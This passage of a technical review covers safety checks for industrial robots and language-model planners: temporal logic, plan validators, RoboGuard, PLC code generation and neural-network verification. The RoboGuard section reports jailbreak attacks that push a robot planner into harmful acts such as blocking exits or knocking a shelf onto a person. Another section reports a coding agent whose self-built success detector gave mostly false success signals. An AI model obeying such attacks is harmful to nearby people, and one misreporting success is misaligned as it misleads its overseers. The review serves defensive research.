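The result depends heavily on what the designer counts as reaction time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey, calculates only 0.236 m for a UR10e, a common robot arm, moving at 5 m/s. But it leaves out C and Z_d, which depend on the sensor, and its reaction time of 4 ms covers two cycles of the arm's controller. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) also counts the time to detect the worker and process the data. If that took 100 ms, the arm and the person would move another 0.66 m closer together.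 The survey's stopping distance also looks too short, since an arm that slows steadily from 5 m/s to zero in the stated 100 ms covers 0.25 m, five times the 0.05 m in the calculation.

In 2025, ISO absorbed the specification into its main standard for industrial robots, as clause 5.14 of ISO 10218-2. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the distance calculation is now a binding part of that standard, and integrators no longer have to combine it with a separate document. The specification also has an alternative that allows contact but limits its force. To use it, the designer needs to know the robot's effective mass and how much force each part of the human body can tolerate.

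### Rules about order and time

Many industrial rules concern the order of events instead of distances. For example, a metal press may run only while its guard is closed. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules as conditions on a sequence of states. Its building blocks are statements that are either true or false in each state, such as *run* for "the press is running" and *closed* for "the guard is closed". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, define four operators that add time: X (in the next state), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The rule for the press becomes

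G(run → closed)

or "always, if the press runs, the guard is closed". The part in brackets is false in only one case, when the press is running and the guard is open. A single such state violates the whole formula, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A checker watching the press can therefore report a violation as soon as it occurs.

The formula G(stop_request → F stopped) means that the press eventually stops after every request. No finite log can prove a violation, because the press might still stop later, so a usable safety rule needs a deadline instead of just "eventually".

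The formula for the press has the same weakness as d > 0. A worker may be able to open the guard faster than the press can stop, in which case the rule is already broken by the time the controller detects the open guard. A lock on the guard solves this. The designer can write G(run → locked) and have the lock release only once the press has stopped.

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to continuous measurements and explicit time limits. Its basic formulas are comparisons such as d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0, and its operators have time intervals, so G_[0,0.6] means "at all times in the next 0.6 seconds". STL has a robustness value, which measures how far a recorded or predicted run is from violating the formula. For "always", the robustness is the lowest value in the interval, and for "eventually" it is the highest. A negative value means the run violates the formula.

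The table shows two runs of the transport robot. In run A, it holds its speed for one period of 0.2 s and then brakes fully. In run B, it accelerates at 1 m/s² for one period and then brakes fully, which is the sequence that appeared acceptable within the optimiser's three-period horizon. The spare distance is d − v²/(2b).

| Time | Run A: distance | Run A: spare distance | Run B: distance | Run B: spare distance |
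|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 0.36 m | 1.00 m | 0.36 m |
| 0.2 s | 0.68 m | 0.04 m | 0.66 m | −0.15 m |
| 0.4 s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.34 m | −0.15 m |
| 0.6 s | 0.20 m | 0.04 m | 0.10 m | −0.15 m |

For the braking condition, the robustness is 0.04 m in run A and −0.15 m in run B. For the weaker constraint d ≥ 0, it is 0.20 m in run A and 0.10 m in run B, even though the robot in run B hits the pallet before the next reading. The robustness of the task, "come within 0.25 m of the pallet within 0.6 seconds", is even more misleading, because the run that ends in a collision scores higher, with 0.15 m for run B and 0.05 m for run A.

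The robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the lower of their two values. A spare distance of 0.04 m and a temperature margin of 3°C would therefore give 0.04, even if the temperature is the more urgent problem, so designers have to scale different quantities before combining them. STL is also harder to reason about than LTL. Tumova and colleagues note that verification problems are generally decidable for LTL but not for STL, which means that no algorithm can settle every STL case.

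### Letting language models do the translation

Few plant engineers write temporal logic, so researchers have tested whether language models can translate written requirements into it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems. With a plain instruction, GPT-4o translated 49 of them (43.8 per cent) correctly. It identified 98.5 per cent of the individual conditions and mostly went wrong in combining them. For example, it read "unless" as "not" when the sentence meant "until". It also left out an implied "eventually", so a result that the system could take some time to compute became one it had to deliver at once.

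Ma and colleagues then had the model break each sentence into a tree of conditions and relations, and used fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. This raised accuracy to 88.4 per cent. Experts repaired the 13 remaining errors within ten minutes using a diagram of the tree, but they already knew which formulas were wrong. The test also excluded requirements with explicit deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, which are common in industrial plants.

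In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements five times, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened 32 times.

A further 23 formulas could be true even when the system was breaking the requirement. This is the worst kind of error for a checker, because it then approves violations. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write that the override is allowed when neither condition applies, without forbidding it when one does. Only 17 per cent of the attempts at this requirement were correct. The equivalent mistake for the press would be G(closed → run), which the press cannot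 violate while the guard is open, even by running.

Translating a requirement into STL can involve converting numbers and units. "Within half an hour" becomes 1,800 seconds, and 10,000 feet becomes 3,048 metres. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to use a calculator for such conversions and tested it on requirements from six fields, including industrial equipment. When answers were compared automatically with reference formulas, the model scored 51 per cent in English and the best commercial model scored 31 per cent. But when people judged a sample by meaning, the small model and two commercial models all scored between 49 and 53 per cent. Much of the apparent lead therefore came from matching the expected form of the answer.

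The 83.12 per cent that Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) report for translating 36 user rules into LTL in *U-Define*, a planning tool for everyday tasks, also needs caution, because it measures how similar the text of each formula is to a version written by a person. G(run → closed) and G(run → not closed) are very similar as text, even though the second forbids what the first requires. One of the rules required someone to give the cook a snack during cooking, but the translation required only the snack, not that it be given during cooking.

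Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests, which have all been superseded. But part of the problem is that some requirements are vague. Ma and colleagues cite an instruction to act "as soon as possible", which has no exact meaning until an engineer defines it.

Researchers have also tried to extract rules from plant documents. *Spec2Control* (2025) uses language models for a related task, turning written descriptions of how a plant should run into control logic. In a paper-making example, it failed to map one control valve to its block in the program. *RISK* (2026) instead uses conventional program analysis to extract actuator limits, rate limits and interlocks from the PLC program. This avoids the ambiguity of prose, but it recovers only the rules that programmers have already implemented, so it misses any hazard they overlooked. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control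 Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that automated extraction still needs human review for safety-critical documents.

### Missing conditions, conflicting rules and unreliable symbols

A checker cannot apply a rule, even a correct one, if it lacks one of the values in the rule. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this with 15 pairs of cases. Each pair had the same command, such as "set machine speed to 100 RPM", in two machine states that required opposite answers. In one pair, the command was safe when a protective light beam was clear and unsafe when something had interrupted it.

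Without the machine's state, none of four language models could reliably tell the two cases in a pair apart, even with all the rules. This was unavoidable because the two cases looked identical to the model, so any fixed answer was right for exactly one of them. When given the state, the models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. The model that solved none refused nearly everything.

A short program that applied the rules directly solved all 15. Since the same rules had defined the right answers, this shows only that the inputs were sufficient. It still suggests that ordinary code should evaluate a rule once it has been formalized. But if the specification omitted the rule about the light beam, that code would approve 100 RPM every time, and comparing the code with the specification would not reveal the mistake.

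The braking condition has such a gap because it treats b as fixed, but a robot carrying a heavy pallet down a ramp may brake much less sharply than an empty one on a level floor. Someone has to notice that load and slope matter before a checker can take them into account. Hazard analysis, incident reports and tests can expose such omissions, but they can't show that every omission has been found.

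Rules can also conflict. Suppose the transport robot must never stop in the opening of a fire door, and must stand still when a person is within 0.57 m. A person standing in the doorway then leaves the robot with no permitted action. BCOOLER's limits on cooling settings sometimes caused the same problem. Engineers can search for such states before deployment and decide which rule takes priority. The search has to cover rules from different parts of the system, because limits in the control program and in the recovery procedures may start to apply at different moments. *RISK* models these interactions as plant conditions change.

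Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous than contradictory limits. A proof covers only the situations that satisfy its assumptions, so if no situation can satisfy all of them, the proof succeeds for any policy, including one that always accelerates.

Finally, every symbol in a formula needs a signal that measures it. The symbol *closed* may represent a switch on the guard, and a strip of tape can hold that switch down while the guard is open. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents a programming assistant for PLCs. Its language model needed an explanation of the sorting machine's layout, because the list of inputs and outputs did not capture what the signals meant. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) uses a language model to link the steps in a food plant's written safety procedure to live machine data, and the system prompts an operator when a link would be unsafe to guess.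 A wrong link could cause a formula to be checked against data from the wrong oven, with no error message.

The specification should therefore record, for each symbol, which signal supplies it, in what unit, how old the reading may be and what value to assume when the reading is missing. A missing guard signal on the press should count as an open guard, and a missing distance reading on the transport robot should count as zero. Some range sensors report their maximum range when no reflection returns, so a pallet wrapped in dark plastic could look like an empty aisle, and the braking condition would still be satisfied until the robot hit the pallet.

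## Checking a whole plan before it runs

A plan validator is a program that tests a complete plan against the safety constraints before any equipment moves. It checks the plan's list of actions using a model of those actions, regardless of how the planner chose them. Planning researchers usually write this model in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The model gives each action preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can start, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false.

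### Simulating a plan step by step

Starting from the initial state, the validator checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects to get the next state, and tests the safety constraints there. It repeats this for every later action, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. If a check fails, the validator reports the step and the condition that failed. The states up to that step form a counterexample, a case in which the plan breaks a rule.

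Suppose a language model proposes the plan "load part, start press, close guard" for the metal press. Under the rule G(run → closed), the press may run only with the guard closed. Loading requires an open guard and a stopped press, and starting requires a part in the press.

| Step | Action | Part loaded | Press running | Guard closed | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial state) | No | No | No | Holds |
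| 1 | Load part | Yes | No | No | Holds |
| 2 | Start press | Yes | Yes | No | Broken |

The validator stops at step 2 and reports that "start press" would leave the press running with the guard open. The planner can then move "close guard" ahead of "start press", and the new plan passes. If the planner moved "close guard" to the beginning instead, the validator would report an unmet precondition of "load part", because nobody can load a part through a closed guard.

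An engineer could instead make a closed guard a precondition of "start press". This would reject the original plan but accept "load part, close guard, start press, open guard", in which the guard opens while the press is running. Testing the rule in every state rejects both plans.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, use VAL, a standard validator for PDDL, to classify plans as valid, safe but short of the goal, or unsafe. The second verdict covers plans such as "load part" on its own, which breaks no rule but achieves nothing. *SafeInferCom* states that any guarantee holds only relative to the model and rules that VAL receives.

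### Model checking covers every branch

Many industrial plans contain branches. Suppose a camera checks whether the part is properly seated after loading. If it is, the station closes the guard and starts the press. If it isn't, the station pushes the part into place and starts the press with the guard open, because the planner omitted the closing step in this branch. A validator that simulates only the expected case approves the plan. A model checker explores both branches and returns the path through the second one as a counterexample.

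A plan with ten yes-or-no decisions can have 1,024 possible paths, and one with twenty can have more than a million. Model checkers record the states they have visited, so they explore what follows each state only once, even if many paths lead to it. There can still be too many states to fit in the computer's memory, and engineers then have to simplify the model.

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) applies model checking to missions for farm robots. In one mission, the robot drives to the northernmost tree and measures the temperature. It takes a carbon dioxide reading if the temperature is below 30°C and a thermal picture otherwise. One language model turns the user's request into a mission plan, and another separately turns the same request into a temporal logic formula. A third model, from a different provider, checks whether example runs that satisfy the formula match the request.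 The model checker SPIN then searches the plan for a run that violates the formula and sends any violation back to the first model for repair.

Zuzuárregui and Carpin keep the first two models apart because they found that even trivial shared information biased the check. The separation doesn't help if both models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, since the plan and the formula then agree. The system uses a restricted form of temporal logic without "always", so that a finite run can settle every formula. It can check that the robot takes the right reading at the right tree, but it can't express the rule for the press.

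### Rejecting a plan and asking for another

The simplest way to connect a validator to a language model is to check the model's finished plan and put any error message into the next prompt. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a population of candidate plans and uses a language model to repair them, given the failing action and its unmet precondition. It ranks invalid plans by the fraction of actions that run before the first failure, so a plan that fails at step 9 of 10 ranks higher as a starting point than one that fails at step 2.

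In *T³ Planner*, Li and Zhao (2025) check navigation plans at three levels. Their planner first proposes a sequence of places, then adds times, and finally writes a motion controller, which they test in simulation. The simulation matters because a plan can have the right places and times and still be unsafe. If the transport robot had to be 0.05 m from the pallet after 0.6 s, it could meet the deadline by keeping its current speed, but the simulation would show that it had far too little room to brake.

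With two reasoning models, Li and Zhao's planner succeeded in more than 97 per cent of tasks in a game with keys and doors and more than 93 per cent of tasks among obstacles. They report success rates 30 to 40 per cent higher than those of a system that translates instructions into formulas and gives them to a conventional planner. Most of that system's failures came from the translation step. People had checked the formulas that Li and Zhao's planner used, which probably accounts for part of its lead.

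Retrying keeps invalid plans away from the equipment, but the model may never produce a valid one, so a station that runs out of attempts needs a safe way to wait.

### Blocking an unsafe next step

A checker can also check actions while the model is building the plan. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates rules from English into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. Software then converts them into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks what each rule still requires. The planner proposes one action at a time. If the action would break a rule, the Safety Chip blocks it, explains the violation and prompts the planner for another.

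For the press, the Safety Chip would accept "load part", block "start press" and report that the guard is open. It also checks the end of the plan. Under the rule "you must close the fridge if you have ever opened it", the planner can't mark the job as finished while the fridge is open.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. In one set of tests, the rules covered only the order in which the agent entered rooms. In the other, they also covered objects and appliances. The safety rate is the percentage of runs without a violation.

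| Method | Room rules: success | Room rules: safety | Object rules: success | Object rules: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the automaton that blocked violations also defined them, and the simulator supplied the exact state of every object. The results with unchecked formulas are more informative. Translation errors let some violations through and blocked enough legitimate actions to reduce the success rate on room rules to 76 per cent, below that of the model with no rules.

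In tests on a real Spot robot with up to ten rules, the Safety Chip again had a safety rate of 100 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the model with the rules in its prompt. With more than five rules, that model never completed a run without a violation. The tests covered only two tasks, each run twice, and newer models may follow long lists of rules better than GPT-4 did. Yang and colleagues also tried three tasks that contradicted the safety rules. The Safety Chip aborted them, while the other planners continued and broke the rules.

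Checking one step at a time can lead a planner into a dead end. The Safety Chip looks for a way to satisfy the remaining rules, but its automaton contains only the rules and not the physical effects of every action, so it may accept a step that leaves the equipment unable to finish. A planner that is still drafting can go back, but a robot that carries out each step immediately may be stuck.

### Testing drafts during generation

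Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and Xu and colleagues found that the models often draft a good plan in these notes and then abandon it. In 84.4 per cent of their largest model's failures on a set of elevator-scheduling problems, the model had already drafted a valid plan. The models were also poor at noticing mistakes, and revised fewer than 37 per cent of their unsafe drafts at the next checkpoint.

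SafeInferCom, released in October 2026, interrupts the model at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. It saves the model's state, prompts the model to write down the plan implied by its notes so far, and sends that plan to VAL. If the plan is valid, SafeInferCom stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model continues from the saved state. If the plan is unsafe, SafeInferCom adds the error message to the model's notes. When the same error appears in three checks in a row, SafeInferCom prompts the model to rethink its whole approach.

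Xu and colleagues tested three models on 500 problems from five standard planning domains, including stacking blocks and routing deliveries. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Method | 7B: success | 14B: success | 32B: success | 32B: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% | 132 s |
| Checking finished plans, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% | 151 s |
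| Stopping at the first valid draft, no feedback | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% | Not reported |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% | 130 s |
| SafeInferCom with up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 116 s |

Interrupting the model is not always better than letting it finish and try again. Retrying did better with the 14B model, although it used about a quarter more text, and the two methods were almost level with the 32B model. Combining them worked best at every model size. In the slowest 5 per cent of runs, SafeInferCom alone took about six minutes or more. That may be acceptable when a robot is waiting for its next job, but it is too slow for the transport robot, which needs a new command every 0.2 s.

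These figures measure how often the system found a valid plan, so a failure doesn't mean an unsafe plan ran. VAL checks the final plan under every method and can reject it. In these domains, "unsafe" mostly means that an action's precondition is unmet, as when a plan moves a block that has another on top of it. The results are good evidence that feedback during generation improves planning, but they provide very little evidence about physical hazards.

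A strong objection to the whole approach is that engineers who have a model good enough to check a plan can often use that model to find one. Fast Downward, a conventional planner that searches the PDDL model directly, solved all 500 problems.

Xu and colleagues reply that language models are more flexible and that some environments have a validator but no ready-made planner. In one such household simulator, SafeInferCom raised the 32B model's success rate from 34 to 52 per cent. Nukapotula and colleagues add that language models can handle goals whose wording doesn't match the available actions, such as a goal that calls for food to be "heated" when the action is "toast". On two sets of problems with such mismatches, Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved 44 per cent of one set and none of the other, while EvoPlan solved 98 to 100 per cent. However, EvoPlan translates the goal's wording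 with a single call to a language model, and a conventional planner could in principle use the same translation. For a factory cell with a fixed list of actions, it may be best to let a language model interpret the request and a conventional planner find the plan.

### Plans that result from malicious instructions

Feedback helps a planner correct its mistakes, but if someone has manipulated the planner into pursuing a harmful goal, feedback may help it do so more effectively. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with RoboGuard, which derives its safety rules without reference to the user's instructions.

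RoboGuard gives a second language model general rules, such as not harming people, and a map of the areas and objects the robot has found. This model never receives the instructions given to the planner. It uses the rules and map to write temporal logic formulas for that place, such as one that forbids driving to where a person is standing. A conventional program converts the formulas into an automaton and runs the proposed plan through it. If the plan fails, RoboGuard substitutes one that follows only the safety formulas.

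Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a person, with 210 simulated trials of each attack. The unprotected planner, based on GPT-4o, carried out only 1.3 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests. It carried out 92.3 per cent when an automated attack searched for wording that got around the model's restrictions. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 per cent. An attacker with full access to the guard's internal state succeeded in 5.2 per cent of trials. With RoboGuard running, the planner still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful instructions produced by the automated attack, all of which had worked without it.

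*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping formal guarantees apart from statistical and empirical evidence, and RoboGuard shows why. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan RoboGuard returns satisfies its formulas. The attacks that still succeeded did so because the formulas were wrong or incomplete, for example when the second model didn't recognise that a hammer could be a weapon. In tests in an office building, removing this model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent, although the proof held in both cases.

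*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that language models write for physical equipment, cites a newer benchmark on which RoboGuard performed worse with a different planner. RoboGuard cut the success rate of the same type of automated attack from 81 to 31 per cent, and attacks based on conceptual deception still succeeded in 94 per cent of cases. The original figure of 2.3 per cent therefore describes one planner and one set of attacks, and shouldn't serve as a general estimate.

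RoboGuard is more flexible than the Safety Chip because it can generate a rule for a person it has only just detected. Unlike with the Safety Chip, however, no expert reviews that rule before the robot uses it.

### PLC programs as plans in code

A PLC program resembles a plan with very many branches. It repeats indefinitely and has to handle any combination of inputs. When a language model writes such a program, engineers can use the same loop of generating, checking and repairing. A compiler first rejects badly formed code, and a model checker then looks for inputs that lead to a violation. The language model receives any compiler error or counterexample and tries again.

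Suppose the model writes this line for the press, leaving out the stop button:

run := (start AND closed) OR run

The press starts only if someone presses the start button while the guard is closed, so a quick test finds nothing wrong. A model checker lets the inputs change between scans and finds a counterexample in two steps. In the first scan, the guard is closed and someone presses start. In the second, the guard is open, but *run* stays true because it was true before. The corrected line is

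run := (start OR run) AND closed

which makes *run* false in any scan where the guard is open.

Li and colleagues report that LLM4PLC, an early system of this kind, raised the rate of successful generation from 47 to 72 per cent. The system added better prompts, extra training, a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker, so the gain isn't due to model checking alone. A later system, Agents4PLC, splits generation and verification among several language-model agents.

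Newer tests show that a program's text can reveal little about its behaviour. *SemaPLC* (2026), a programming system released with its own benchmarks, marks a task complete only after external checks confirm it, including a run on a live PLC runtime. Li and colleagues report that SemaPLC and its competitors were within 10 points of each other on 65 project tasks when scored only on program structure. When the score instead compared the running programs' behaviour with that of a reference program, SemaPLC scored 52.2 and the others between 22.4 and 31.4, so even the best system was far from matching the reference. On *PLCWorld*, which connects each program to a simulated plant, a leading model solved 82.7 per cent of the easy cases and 25.1 per cent of the hard ones.

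Model checking also depends on choosing the right property. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark that includes PLC programs with hidden malicious code that makes them run forever. These programs would have passed the obvious safety rule for a valve, because a program that hangs may never issue the forbidden command, even though the plant no longer has a working controller. The specification also has to require that every scan finishes.

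Tests written by a language model are an unreliable alternative. In another study that Li and colleagues cite, generated tests exercised most of the code in simple and moderately complex control blocks but often specified the wrong expected results. Separating the checker from the generator works better. In a commissioning study, a small language model made up plans for 21 of 22 tasks that had no answer, and an external acceptance layer rejected all of those plans.

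### What a valid plan can still get wrong

A plan that passes the check works in the validator's model, but that model may describe the wrong situation. Planetarium, a benchmark cited by Li and colleagues, had GPT-4o translate written descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. A planner could solve 94.4 per cent of the translations, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. In roughly 70 per cent of cases, then, a validator could have approved a plan for the wrong problem. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but a validator still can't detect this kind of error, because it can check the plan only against the translated problem.

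An incomplete map has a similar effect. In one of RoboGuard's trials on the real robot, the planner was instructed to collide with a person, but the map didn't contain anyone yet, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about people. It let the robot explore, which was harmless at that stage, and added the rule once the robot detected someone. If the sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule to enforce. The plant may also change after approval, which can make a correct verdict out of date.

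The models used to check plans often leave out physics altogether. In PDDL, the only effect of "drive to pallet 7" is that the transport robot is at pallet 7, so the plan is equally valid whether the robot arrives at 0.1 m/s or 1.6 m/s. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard has the same limit and that its logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on how the robot moves.

Plans can also fail because of geometry. The step "load part" can be valid even if the robot arm can't reach the press. Li and colleagues describe programs for ABB industrial robots that passed checks on their text and meaning but failed in the manufacturer's simulator, because a target was out of reach or a suction gripper released its load at the wrong height.

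EvoPlan addresses some of these problems by checking the planned motion before the robot moves. Navigation software converts each action into a path, and the system tests the path against limits on speed and clearance. If a path fails, the planner has to find another plan. Nukapotula and colleagues derive the limits, such as a minimum clearance of 0.48 m, from recordings of people steering robots. These limits describe how people usually drive, so establishing that a particular robot with a particular load can stop in time still requires the braking condition.

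### Replacing the validator with a learned judge

Writing a model of every action takes work, and a detailed simulation can be slow. Some researchers therefore train or prompt a neural network to predict whether a plan or program will succeed. Li and colleagues describe a language model that simulates robot code in text without running it and reportedly performs about as well as methods that do run the code. Such a predictor can be much faster than a physical simulation, and it accepts rules in ordinary language. It has little speed advantage over a validator like VAL on a short symbolic plan, because VAL can check one very quickly.

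The main drawback of a learned judge is that it loses VAL's guarantee. VAL's verdict follows from the model and the rules, whereas a learned judge can be wrong about a case that the rules clearly settle. Retrying increases the risk. If a judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten unsafe plans is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A planner that revises its plans to satisfy the judge may get an unsafe plan accepted even sooner.

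Models trained to judge whether a robot has completed its task can have high error rates. Li and colleagues report a case in which a coding agent built its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The detector later signalled success 699 times, and 91 per cent of those signals were wrong.

Learned judges can still catch problems that formal rules don't cover. On 24 laboratory protocols for liquid-handling robots, a check that combined written rules with a language model scored up to 0.968 on a measure of detection accuracy where 1 is perfect. The rules alone scored 0.741, and the language models alone scored at most 0.909. A plant can get some of this benefit without weakening the validator's guarantee by running the learned judge after the validator and allowing it only to reject plans. The judge may then delay work by rejecting a sound plan, but it can't let through a plan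 that the validator has rejected.

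## Proving in advance what a neural controller will do

A validator can check every action in a plan because a plan is a finite list, but a policy network has no such list because it must choose an action for every distance and speed the transport robot may encounter. Neural-network verification checks only whether the network's output stays within given limits for every input in a given region.

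A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question using the network's weights. It returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the network's output breaks the limits. If it runs out of time, it returns no answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many of the networks that verifiers handle consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is active when its input is positive and passes the number through unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. This network has two of them:

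u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x is the robot's distance from the pallet, between 0 and 2 m, and u is the speed at which it should drive. The robot's usual policy sets an acceleration, but using speed here keeps the arithmetic short. The specification requires u to be between 0 and 1 m/s.

The quickest check is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The first unit outputs between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so the output, which is their difference, must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is too wide to prove the limit because it allows for combinations that cannot occur. The first unit outputs 2 only when x is 2, and the second unit then outputs 1, not 0.

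The second unit becomes active at x = 1, so the verifier can split the problem there:

- For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is inactive and u = x, which ranges from 0 to 1.
- For x from 1 to 2, both units are active and u = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The exact range is therefore 0 to 1, and the specification holds. The robot drives at 1 m/s until it is a metre away, then slows in proportion to the remaining distance.

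In the second case, the verifier also has to keep the formula x − (x − 1), so that x cancels and leaves 1. Even after the split, interval arithmetic alone subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from a number between 1 and 2 and gives a range of 0 to 2.

### From two units to thousands

Bound propagation carries limits through the network one layer at a time. Interval arithmetic is its crudest form. Better versions use two straight lines to bound the output of each undecided unit, one that could be active or inactive in the region. In the example, the second unit's output is never more than x/2, so u is at least x − x/2, which is never negative. The output is also never less than α(x − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1, so u is at most x − α(x − 1), whose maximum in the region is 2 − α. With α = 0 the bound is 2, no better than before, but with α = 1 it is 1, so a verifier that tunes the slope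 can prove the limit here without splitting.

Larger networks have many undecided units, and the small gaps between the lines add up. If the resulting bounds are too loose to prove the property, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive, and bounds each case separately. It discards any case whose bounds prove the property and splits the others again, until it has discarded every case, found a counterexample or reached its time limit.

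Solver-based methods translate the question into equations and inequalities, then search for an input that breaks the limit. In the example, the solver looks for an x between 0 and 2 with u above 1. If it proves that none exists, the limit holds. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything in such a network except the activation functions is linear, and that standard linear programming handles linear formulas easily. Each ReLU adds an either-or choice. Mixed-integer programming represents this choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1, while satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers use logical alternatives.

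In the worst case, all these methods must check 2ⁿ cases for a network with n undecided units, or about 10⁹⁰ cases for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth on every network. In practice, verifiers often finish because a good bound can eliminate a huge number of cases at once.

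### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex was an early demonstration that verification could work on networks built for practical use. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search. The solver then repairs these violations one by one and splits on a unit only when repairs aren't enough, so many units never need a split.

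Katz and colleagues tested their verification method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised tools had managed only about 10 to 20 units in one hidden layer. The networks took in the speeds and courses of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and output either advice to turn or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft could carry on. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

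Some of these proofs originally took days, and some runs never finished. The same networks are now a routine exercise at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools gave a definite answer to all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, showing that the network breaks the rule.

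### What verifiers can do in 2026

In 2025, eight teams competed in VNN-COMP on 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the competition grew to eleven teams and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples.

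The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of problems. The time limits are averages per problem.

| Network's task | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | About 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a small drone | 275 | About 27 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
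| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 600 s | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Each proof in the last row covers only small changes to one particular image, in some cases to a single pixel, so these results don't show that size no longer matters. The safety certificates have far fewer parameters, but their proofs have to cover the whole bounded state space of the equipment. A policy that must be safe at any distance and speed needs this broader kind of proof.

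The power-grid row shows the value of verification over testing. The networks in this row predict generator settings for a given demand, and the verifiers check whether small changes in demand could lead to settings that overload a line or break another physical limit. The designers chose the size of these changes so that a simple automated search found no violations, but the verifiers found six.

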